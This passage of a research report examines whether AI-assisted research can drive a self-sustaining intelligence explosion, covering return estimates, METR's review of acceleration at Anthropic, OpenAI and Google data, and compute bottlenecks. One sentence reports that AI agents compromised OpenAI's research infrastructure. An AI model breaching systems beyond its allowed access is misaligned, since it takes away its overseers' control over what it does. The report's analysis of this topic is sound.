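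The return for this side is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. At 3.45, each doubling of cumulative research cuts the share of tasks that only humans can do by a factor of about 2.5. This raises the maximum amount of research the lab could do with unlimited AI labour about 11-fold, although a twofold rise would be enough.

Both central figures are above 1, but one is only slightly above. To test how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from its plausible range. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Only output per unit of compute improved too slowly in 37%, only the share of tasks did in 7%, and both did in the remaining 7%. The median return for the share of tasks was 2.01 in the simulations, well below the headline figure of 3.45.

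The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence and, as he points out, not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Much of that evidence is weak and describes AI research as it used to be. A firmer result is that output per unit of compute had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. Acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

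The model omits factors that could change the answer in either direction. It does not include compute for experiments, so it cannot show whether a shortage would stop the loop. It also excludes full automation of research and treats better-than-human judgement about which ideas to pursue as only an efficiency gain. Tadepalli notes that in other forecasts, such judgement plays a large part in an explosion.

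### What one more point of capability is worth

Cunningham and colleagues calibrated the loop in a different way, by asking how much a better model helps researchers now. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to combine results from many benchmarks into one score. Their calculation has three links:

- **From research to efficiency.** They estimated that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency had both been roughly tripling each year, so a doubling of research buys about one doubling of efficiency.
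- **From efficiency to capability.** A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, judging by how scores have risen with training compute.
- **From capability back to research.** For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must bring about another doubling of research effort, which requires roughly 15% more research productivity per point.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have passed the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

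No one has measured that directly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 with the coding agent Claude Code. Studies from around that time did not conclusively show that AI made engineers faster, and one found that it slowed experienced programmers down. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%.

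The 9% is an estimate rather than a measurement, and it is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and research as a whole gains less than engineering work because it also needs other inputs. However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect later points to bring larger gains than earlier ones. If the gain per point had risen evenly from zero to 18%, the average would still be 9%, but the latest models would already have passed the threshold. In a summary for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call this link the most uncertain one and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

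Spending offers another way to estimate how much each point on the index adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use older data on the trade-off between training compute and running compute to infer that one more point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. The effect on research effort depends on AI labour's role in research, which they measure by its share of research spending. If AI labour took all the spending, each point would add 15% to 30% to research effort, which at least reaches the threshold. If it took half, each point would add 7.5% to 15%, which reaches the threshold only at the top of the range. By this method, acceleration could not sustain itself until AI labour took at least about half of research spending.

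No company has published that share, but OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting point is unknown, so this shows that the share is rising quickly but not how close it is to half.

### Naam's larger shortfall

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, estimated in September 2026 that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. By comparison, the gap between 9% and 15% is less than a factor of two. He expects AI to progress very fast by the standards of other technologies, but without a sudden explosion. He adds that forecasters have often underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so. In a follow-up essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, he calls his estimate a "tentative calibration" and expects to revise it as better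 data arrives.

Much of his supporting evidence comes from inside OpenAI. Researchers there came to use 124 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per person, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If that relationship were constant, doubling token use would raise the number of experiments by only about 7%. The number of experiments is a crude measure of research, since it also depends on the supply of chips, and agents may help people choose better experiments as well as run more. Even so, the gap between the two figures is a reason not to treat AI activity as AI research output.

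Naam disagrees with the other models mainly about how much extra AI researchers contribute. In Forethought's illustrative model, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour multiplies the rate of software improvement by about 2.6. Naam thinks the best data on large teams of agents shows logarithmic or worse returns, at least on hard problems. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of the team adds the same amount to its output.

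Such a loop cannot sustain itself if each doubling of efficiency requires a fixed percentage more research than the last. Suppose a team produces 10 units of research and each doubling of its size adds 1 more, so its output goes 10, 11, 12, 13, 14. If the research required for the next doubling of efficiency also starts at 10 units but rises by 10% each time, the requirement goes 10, 11, 12.1, 13.3, 14.6. The team falls behind at the third step, and the gap keeps growing.

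Whether AI research behaves this way depends on how well it divides into parts. Naam grants that output can grow in proportion to the number of agents when their jobs are independent. An AI company has many separate things to test and improve, so a million agents can work on different problems. But if progress depends on a few deep ideas, most of the agents might repeat one another's attempts. Large teams have also had striking successes, such as when roughly 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in an 88-hour run. Naam replies that the number of agents doesn't measure how much each one contributed.

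Naam's figure may differ from that of Cunningham and colleagues partly because of the productivity data. Their 9% relies on the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported, but technical workers in a METR survey in early 2026 reported gains of only 1.4-fold to twofold. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains would be about 2% to 4% per point. The loop would then need to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range.

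His figure is also compatible with an r slightly above 1. Most estimates of r describe what would happen if AI did all the research, whereas the shortfall describes a loop in which people still do much of it. The loop could be several times too weak to sustain itself today and become strong enough as AI takes over more of the work. Naam doubts this because full automation would not remove diminishing returns. He expects a self-sustaining loop would need conceptual breakthroughs.

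Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes another sceptical estimate, by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more than the last. Using their own model, they concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, because r can be above 1 even while ideas get harder to find, as it was for chips.

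### Weak points in the data

The speed of algorithmic progress is the most important number and one of the least certain. Tadepalli averaged four estimates, giving half the weight to the first. Dividing each estimate by his figure for staff growth shows how much the result depends on that weighting.

| Evidence | Yearly growth in efficiency | Return it would imply alone |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models, adjusted for hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
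| Compute to train language models | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Compute to train image classifiers | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Language-model gains that do not depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

The last row comes from a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of about 2.6 came from changes that help more as training runs get larger. If that pattern is inherent to the technology, better algorithms would achieve much less on a fixed stock of chips than they did while the stock was growing. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability eventually stagnates once compute stops growing, however good the algorithms become. They also offer a more hopeful explanation, which is that developers may have found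 methods suited to large scale because they knew they would soon have more chips, and might have looked for different methods if the supply had been fixed.

Compute also makes it hard to measure research input, the other half of the ratio. The number of researchers and the number of chips available for their experiments both grew quickly, so the historical record doesn't show how much of the progress came from each. Counting only researchers credits them with some of the progress that came from the extra chips. When Tadepalli includes compute for experiments, research inputs grow about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold. With his central figure for efficiency growth, the return would then fall from 1.07 to 0.80, which predicts a slowdown instead of an acceleration. Whitfill and Wu tried to separate the effects of labour and compute statistically, but their results were inconclusive.

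The staff and efficiency data also cover different periods. Tadepalli's staff figures mostly start in late 2022, while the price data covers April 2024 to November 2025 and the other three efficiency series go back to about 2012. And headcount is a poor measure of research effort at a company that is hiring salespeople and lawyers along with researchers.

Tadepalli's higher return, which is for the share of tasks, depends on benchmarks. His estimate of how much work a longer time horizon covers includes only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and none that took more than 18.5 hours. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons on real research tasks at OpenAI are much shorter than benchmarks suggest, and that from June to October 2026 they grew much more slowly than METR's trend.

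Tadepalli's estimate depends on how fast time horizons grow, so shorter horizons alone would not lower it. With his other baseline figures unchanged, the return would fall to 1 only if the doubling time rose from 131 days to about 15 months. Newer data suggests that horizons are doubling faster than every 15 months. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in March, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. So the length of task at which they succeed about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. Growth may have been slower at the 80% success rate used in Naam's comparison.

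### Experiments that could narrow the range

More years of the same data would help only a little as long as researchers and chips keep increasing together. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 article by Ho and Whitfill, calls for a different approach. In the most direct experiment on Cunningham and colleagues' list, an AI company would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and compute. If teams with twice the labour and the same compute made almost twice as much progress, a fixed supply of chips would be less of an obstacle than many people fear. If they made hardly any more progress, the loop would probably stall for lack of compute to run experiments.

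Such a trial would take researchers and chips away from work the company considers more valuable. Varying AI labour instead of human labour would be less disruptive. The company could disrupt work even less by asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but managers make these trade-offs regularly as part of their jobs.

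A randomised trial could also measure how much a more capable model adds to research, which is the weakest part of the calibration. A company could give some researchers the newest model and others the previous one, then compare the difference in their progress with the 15% threshold. Research output varies so much between people and months that a small trial would struggle to detect a 15% difference. A wider gap between the models would make the effect easier to detect but might hide a recent increase in the value of each point.

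Companies could provide other numbers without running a trial. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and how well agents do on real training problems for a given cost. They also want estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several sizes of training run, to show how far the gains depend on scale. Tadepalli's simulations suggest starting with the rate of efficiency progress. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his two conditions hold, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%.

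OpenAI has already asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, which is close to what the proposed survey would ask. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If a team's output were proportional to its headcount, the second answer would mean that the agents make the remaining people about 1.7 times as productive, well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported.

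## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies would probably be the first to notice if progress were about to stall, because they test new models months before the public sees them and know how much work went into each one. So far they report no stall. In late 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. The change looked smaller at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and at Google DeepMind it was too small to distinguish from chance.

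### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November. METR's researchers worked on it from 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic's invitation. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such reviews, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

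According to METR's summary, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *thezvi*, Anthropic shared with METR benchmark scores for its unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys, counts of code written, and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

In the main published calculation, METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. They rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data included three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. An earlier estimate from Anthropic, without the newest models,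 was 1.7.

METR also considered the interviews and other internal data, and judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast. It would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3x or 3x.

METR is confident that training compute, the simplest explanation for the acceleration, did not start growing faster. Compute kept growing and contributing to progress, but a steady contribution can't explain a change of pace. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration in late 2025, but Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the report, that they don't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On a simple reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic without AI's help would be progressing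 about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The 80% is very uncertain. The timing gives it some support, since the scores began rising faster around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Researchers also told METR that they now found promising directions by having Claude try many ideas at once. Staff polls gave far higher numbers, with users of the best internal model reporting that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these numbers as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

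Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

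There are still some reasons to trust METR's judgement. Its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and it did not simply repeat what Anthropic had published. Anthropic said in its August risk report that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, and METR concluded that this understated the acceleration. Anthropic's private numbers gave 1.97, just under two. The difference mattered because Anthropic had promised stronger security once AI made its research twice as fast. In November Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

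### Other explanations for the doubling

Toby Ord reads the published scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, which usually brings a one-time jump in capability. A line fitted through scores that include the jump will look steeper than the underlying trend. After allowing for this, Ord finds progress was only about 1.4 times as fast, Rodriguez reports. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic had left unredacted, and not the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR does say it took the doubling more seriously because of the hidden evidence. That is a fair answer to the charge that METR relied on one graph, but readers have to accept evidence they can't see.

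Anthropic may also have been catching up. Its acceleration looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own past. A company that is behind can speed up by adopting methods that already work elsewhere, but only until it catches up. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio. METR also says Anthropic's models may have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models were. Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced.

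Another possible explanation is faster growth in spending and other inputs. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that this seems to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis doesn't establish how much came from AI. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out spending as a cause, because companies also spend money on experiments and on running AI agents.

Epoch AI looked for acceleration across several measures of capability and found it in three, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers. Harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much. METR raises the same concern about Anthropic's index, but it also gives an example of progress that the index misses. Scores on mathematics tests have not accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

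### Smaller changes at Google and OpenAI

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety report on the model of that name, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The finding is based on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists and an internal index of 92 tests. AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed human work. The share of changes that staff handed over entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. People still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out what had gone wrong in training.

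Google's index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, about 30% faster than the 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only a few months of data, the result fits a real 30% acceleration about as well as it fits none. The 30% figure is also close to the bottom of the range that METR considers plausible for Anthropic. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more investment and computing power rather than to help from AI.

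Six weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, seemed to disagree, saying that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the capabilities of Google's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He gave no measurement to replace the October one, and he had an interest in presenting Google as a leader. But both statements could be true. Google had released several new models, which may have gained more from AI's help than Argon did. AI could also be contributing a great deal without speeding up progress if ideas are getting harder to find, because some of its work would go into preventing a slowdown.

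OpenAI's figures also suggest a smaller change than Anthropic's. Another iXBT article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that the leading models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index. Epoch's own estimate, which starts in late 2024, is 14 points a year. OpenAI's figure is about 17% higher, but the two come from different organisations and cover overlapping periods, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much the pace has changed.

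AI use inside OpenAI has changed much more than that. Between May and October, the daily work that agents did for each researcher rose from half an eight-hour workday to 5.7 workdays. In a small poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career human engineer using a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

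Agents are much better at some research tasks than at others. Without help, they completed 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 35% of requests to launch one, and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models. Unevenness like this could produce a growth spurt. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks.

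### Benchmarks and real research tasks

Outside tests suggest that AI can already complete much longer tasks. METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, according to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the most powerful models could manage tasks of 30 to 40 hours. A newer METR report is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

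Naam argues that numbers like these greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Using the companies' own records, he estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. The lengths predicted from benchmark scores are roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long.

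Some of the gap comes from how METR measures task length. It uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might count as more than two hours on METR's scale. The rest of the gap is probably because benchmark tasks need clear instructions and a result that can be scored, whereas a researcher's request may depend on unwritten knowledge of the project or turn out to be impossible.

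However, the size of the gap at one time is little evidence of the trend. If real tasks were always 33 times shorter than benchmark tasks, they would be about five doublings behind. At Tadepalli's rate of one doubling every 131 days, taken from METR's earlier data, they would lag by a little under two years. Progress after that delay would be just as fast. Naam grants that exponential growth would close even a hundredfold gap in seven doublings. His more important claim is that, at 80% success, the gap widened between June and October.

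OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the first two, assuming that tasks in the two groups average three and six hours and that success falls with task length along a standard S-shaped curve.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
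| Length of task completed half the time | about 54 minutes | about 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Length of task completed 80% of the time | about 13 minutes | about 17 minutes |

The length of task that agents could finish half the time doubled about every five months, which is somewhat slower than METR's trend and starts from a much lower level. The length they could finish 80% of the time hardly changed. So Naam and his critics may both be right, because agents have become much more likely to finish a long task without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

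The 80% row is less reliable than the other because it extends the curve far below the shortest tasks in the data. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The table understates progress if they moved on to harder work as the agents improved, and overstates it if they learned to avoid the agents' weak points.

Reliability matters less when results are easy to check. If a computer can test them, an agent that fails half the time is still useful, because a researcher can run it several times and keep what works. Otherwise someone has to read everything the agent produces. In the six months to July, people had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

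### Eight times the code

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much extra research this might represent. The assumptions are his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with them.

Researchers also have to choose questions, design experiments and interpret results. Suppose that coding took half their time before AI, and that AI helps only with the coding. In a formula that economists often use for work with two inputs, called Cobb–Douglas, each input is raised to the power of its share:

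output of a researcher = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work then gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the output. Research progress also depends on compute for experiments. Kwa uses an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and compute has an exponent of 0.45. With no extra compute, the eightfold increase in code therefore speeds up research by a factor of 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8.

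Even this estimate may be too high. In an earlier METR trial, programmers added roughly 1.8 times as many lines of code to a task when they could use AI, though that figure was very uncertain. If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold rise is really about 4.4-fold, and the final speed-up is about 1.5-fold. AI also makes it easy to write software that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's unfinished tasks. But AI probably also helps with some of the other half of the job, which would raise the estimate.

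The eightfold increase in code is evidence against one kind of bottleneck, in which every experiment needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. In that case, even if AI did all the coding instantly, researchers could at most double their other work by spending all their time on it, so they could use only twice as much code. Either code can partly substitute for other research work, or much of the new code isn't worth very much. One reader of Kwa's post described something closer to the second case. The reader's team could test product ideas faster and more cheaply than before, but found good ones about as often.

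### What would a coming stall look like?

None of the three companies had reached a plateau by autumn 2026, since each one's index was rising at least as fast as before. METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, and data, and saw no evidence of a significant one within the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the review. The forecast also covers only a year, and a system that became superintelligent and later ran out of discoveries would look the same as any other at this stage.

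An acceleration also doesn't show that AI progress can sustain itself. If AI doubled the speed of research but never increased it again, progress would continue at the higher speed without accelerating further. METR saw some signs that growth had sped up further in recent months. If that continued, it would be more informative than the doubling. But a growth spurt would begin the same way, as in the earlier example where AI could improve all but 1% of the process.

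The clearest warning of a stall would be capability growing more slowly while effort kept rising. OpenAI already publishes some of the data an outsider would need to check for this. Its median researcher used about $1,500 worth of agent work a day in September and $2,400 in October. If that spending kept climbing for a year or two while the capability index rose less each quarter, diminishing returns would be a likely explanation.

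Even then, the slowdown might come from the tests. When models can solve nearly every problem in a benchmark, their scores level off whether or not the models are still improving. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the best-known chart of AI progress might soon be obsolete.

A company can also slow down on purpose. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and later restored it with tighter restrictions. The amount of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful work, fell sharply for several weeks. On a graph of training activity, that drop could easily look like the start of a stall, though OpenAI had not run short of ideas, data or chips.

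## Could a shortage of computing power stop progress?

A shortage of computing power would probably slow AI progress without stopping it. Researchers with no new chips could still look for better algorithms, but they could test fewer ideas, and some of the best methods might show little benefit on the models they had enough computing power to train. How much progress slowed would depend on which use of the chips ran short and how well extra AI researchers could make up for missing experiments.

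### Three uses for the same chips

AI research needs chips for the final training run that produces a new model, for the experiments that test ideas beforehand, and for running the AI systems that help with the research. Experiments take the most. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%. Epoch AI finds that final runs also took the smaller share at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies. Companies behind the leaders could in theory run fewer experiments by copying what already works. These two still use so much compute on experiments that they may be hard to do without, though three companies are too few to be sure.

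If final training runs could not get bigger, new models could improve only through better algorithms and data. The compute used in these runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency has grown about threefold a year. Measured in doublings, bigger runs accounted for more than half of the combined growth.

A shortage of chips for experiments would leave ideas untested, and it is rarely possible to tell from theory alone whether a change will help. A shortage of chips for running AI researchers would limit how many a company could use. This second shortage eases as models need less computing power to run. In Tadepalli's simulations, that kind of progress most often had the lower return.

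In 2025, Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argued that companies so short of chips were unlikely to let AI systems doing research freely use billions of dollars' worth. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of computing power going to coding agents is evidence against this. But more agents may not help much. METR tested agents on NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors estimated that their own work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

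### Can researchers replace experiments?

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is zero for left and right shoes, because extra left shoes are useless on their own, and very high for two brands of petrol. In AI research, the inputs that matter most for this question are labour and the compute used for experiments.

Suppose that the two have equal weight and that compute is fixed. If L is the amount of research labour compared with the start, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity, a standard formula gives:

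research output = (½ × L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½)^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 0.5, this simplifies to 2 / (1 + 1/L). As L grows, 1/L shrinks towards zero and output approaches 2, so unlimited labour can at most double research output. For any elasticity below 1, the cap is 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 11 | 16 |
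| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | no cap |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | no cap |

The caps limit the speed of research, so once research reached one, progress would continue but slow down, as it does for a human team of fixed size. If every doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate, a 16-fold speed-up disappears after four doublings, and a twofold speed-up after one.

Even without a cap, acceleration might not sustain itself. At an elasticity of 1, labour has to grow 100-fold to raise output tenfold, so each doubling of AI labour produces only half a doubling of research output. The returns to research, r, would then have to be above 2 instead of above 1, and even the central estimate for language models was 1.89.

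Economists' estimates of the elasticity mostly come from other industries. One for American manufacturing is 0.7, which would cap AI research at about five times its present speed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that the full range of such estimates implies caps between 2 and about 100 times the present speed, and gives several reasons to distrust the estimates. The data usually comes from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas AI could raise it many thousandfold. The estimates also account for additional workers but not smarter ones. Over longer periods, companies reorganise their work around whatever they have plenty of, which pushes the elasticity towards 1.

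Forethought also considers the lower caps implausible. A cap of five would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers, given today's chips, could make progress only five times as fast. That does sound low, but this is an intuition, since nobody has observed such researchers. Forethought's best guess is an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, which implies a cap of at least 32. It estimates a 10–40% chance that, despite the bottleneck, a year of software improvements could match the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

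### Two answers from the same four companies

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. For *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, first posted in July 2025, they collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The data has 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year.

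Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee. At an elasticity of 2, for example, a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of compute would lead to about 20% more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu's first calculation, based on raw compute, gives an elasticity of 2.58. At that elasticity, a fixed stock of chips would not cap research.

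The second calculation counts how many experiments a company could run on models close in size to its largest. As the models grew, the price of these experiments rose faster than wages. Companies responded by spending a larger share of their money on compute instead of switching to labour, as buyers do when they can't manage without something. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the lowest value the model allows. At zero the cap is 1, so extra researchers without extra experiments would add nothing.

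Neither answer is reliable. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs that year. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but it can change quickly. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, even though its yearly spending on research compute was rising from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion.

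The assumption weakens the second calculation most, because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance. The first is fragile too, because its elasticity drops from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, if the price of compute is calculated differently. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 would still let research go about 325 times faster, so the bottleneck might not matter until late in a surge. All the data comes from years when people did the research, and AI researchers might be better or worse at working with few experiments.

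### Smaller and cheaper experiments

Companies could work around a shortage by running smaller experiments. If a test with a thousandth of the final model's compute reliably predicts the result at full size, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. With a fixed stock of chips, this is a one-time gain unless researchers keep learning how to get the same information from even smaller tests. AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, find bugs before a run starts and stop unpromising runs early.

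Better algorithms might also relieve the shortage. When efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Because both inputs grow together, it no longer matters how well one can replace the other. Acceleration would again require only an r above 1.

This doesn't work if researchers need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the newest one. A company that puts all its efficiency gains into a stronger model still needs 1% of that model's compute for a test at 1% of its size. Forethought replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips for ten years, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. But the number of researchers grew enormously over the same years, which could have hidden the effect of the shortage.

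Both ways out also depend on small models being a good guide to large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides mixed evidence on this. In its revised results, the total efficiency gain is 3,360-fold, roughly half the earlier figure, but most of it still comes from two changes that help more at larger scale.

The larger change was the switch from LSTMs, an older design for language models, to Transformers, the design behind today's. Transformers needed about an eighth as much compute as LSTMs to reach an easy performance target and a twenty-ninth as much to reach a harder one. At the scale of 2023's large models, the estimated advantage is about 350-fold. A small test would have shown that Transformers were better but would have badly understated their advantage at large scale.

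The other change was a correction to the balance between model size and the amount of training text. Researchers had got this balance wrong partly because they worked it out on small models. At those sizes, the old and new balances performed about equally well. As models grew, the old one needed increasingly more compute than the new one, reaching 3.7 times as much at 2023 scale.

The other improvements to the Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues tested helped by about the same factor at every model size, so researchers could have judged them correctly from small experiments. Their study also shows how to spot a method that works better at large scale by training models of several sizes and checking whether its advantage grows. But their largest model had only 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards. The 350-fold figure is therefore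 a long extrapolation from small experiments, which they themselves warn against.

On this evidence, a freeze on chips would probably do little harm to routine improvements. It would do more harm to the search for a successor to the Transformer, especially if the new design performed worse than existing ones at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues think such methods could exist but don't identify any.

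### How long can the supply keep growing?

The stock of chips is growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that the world's total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Capital spending on AI across all companies is approaching $1 trillion a year.

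Training runs have also grown by lasting longer. Epoch AI estimates that their length has increased about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and will reach nine months around 2027. Beyond nine months, a company would usually do better to start later with better chips and methods. Together, a 3.3-fold yearly increase in chips and a 1.4-fold yearly increase in training time raise training compute about 4.6-fold a year, close to its historical growth. Once training time stops increasing, companies will need to add chips faster to keep up the same pace.

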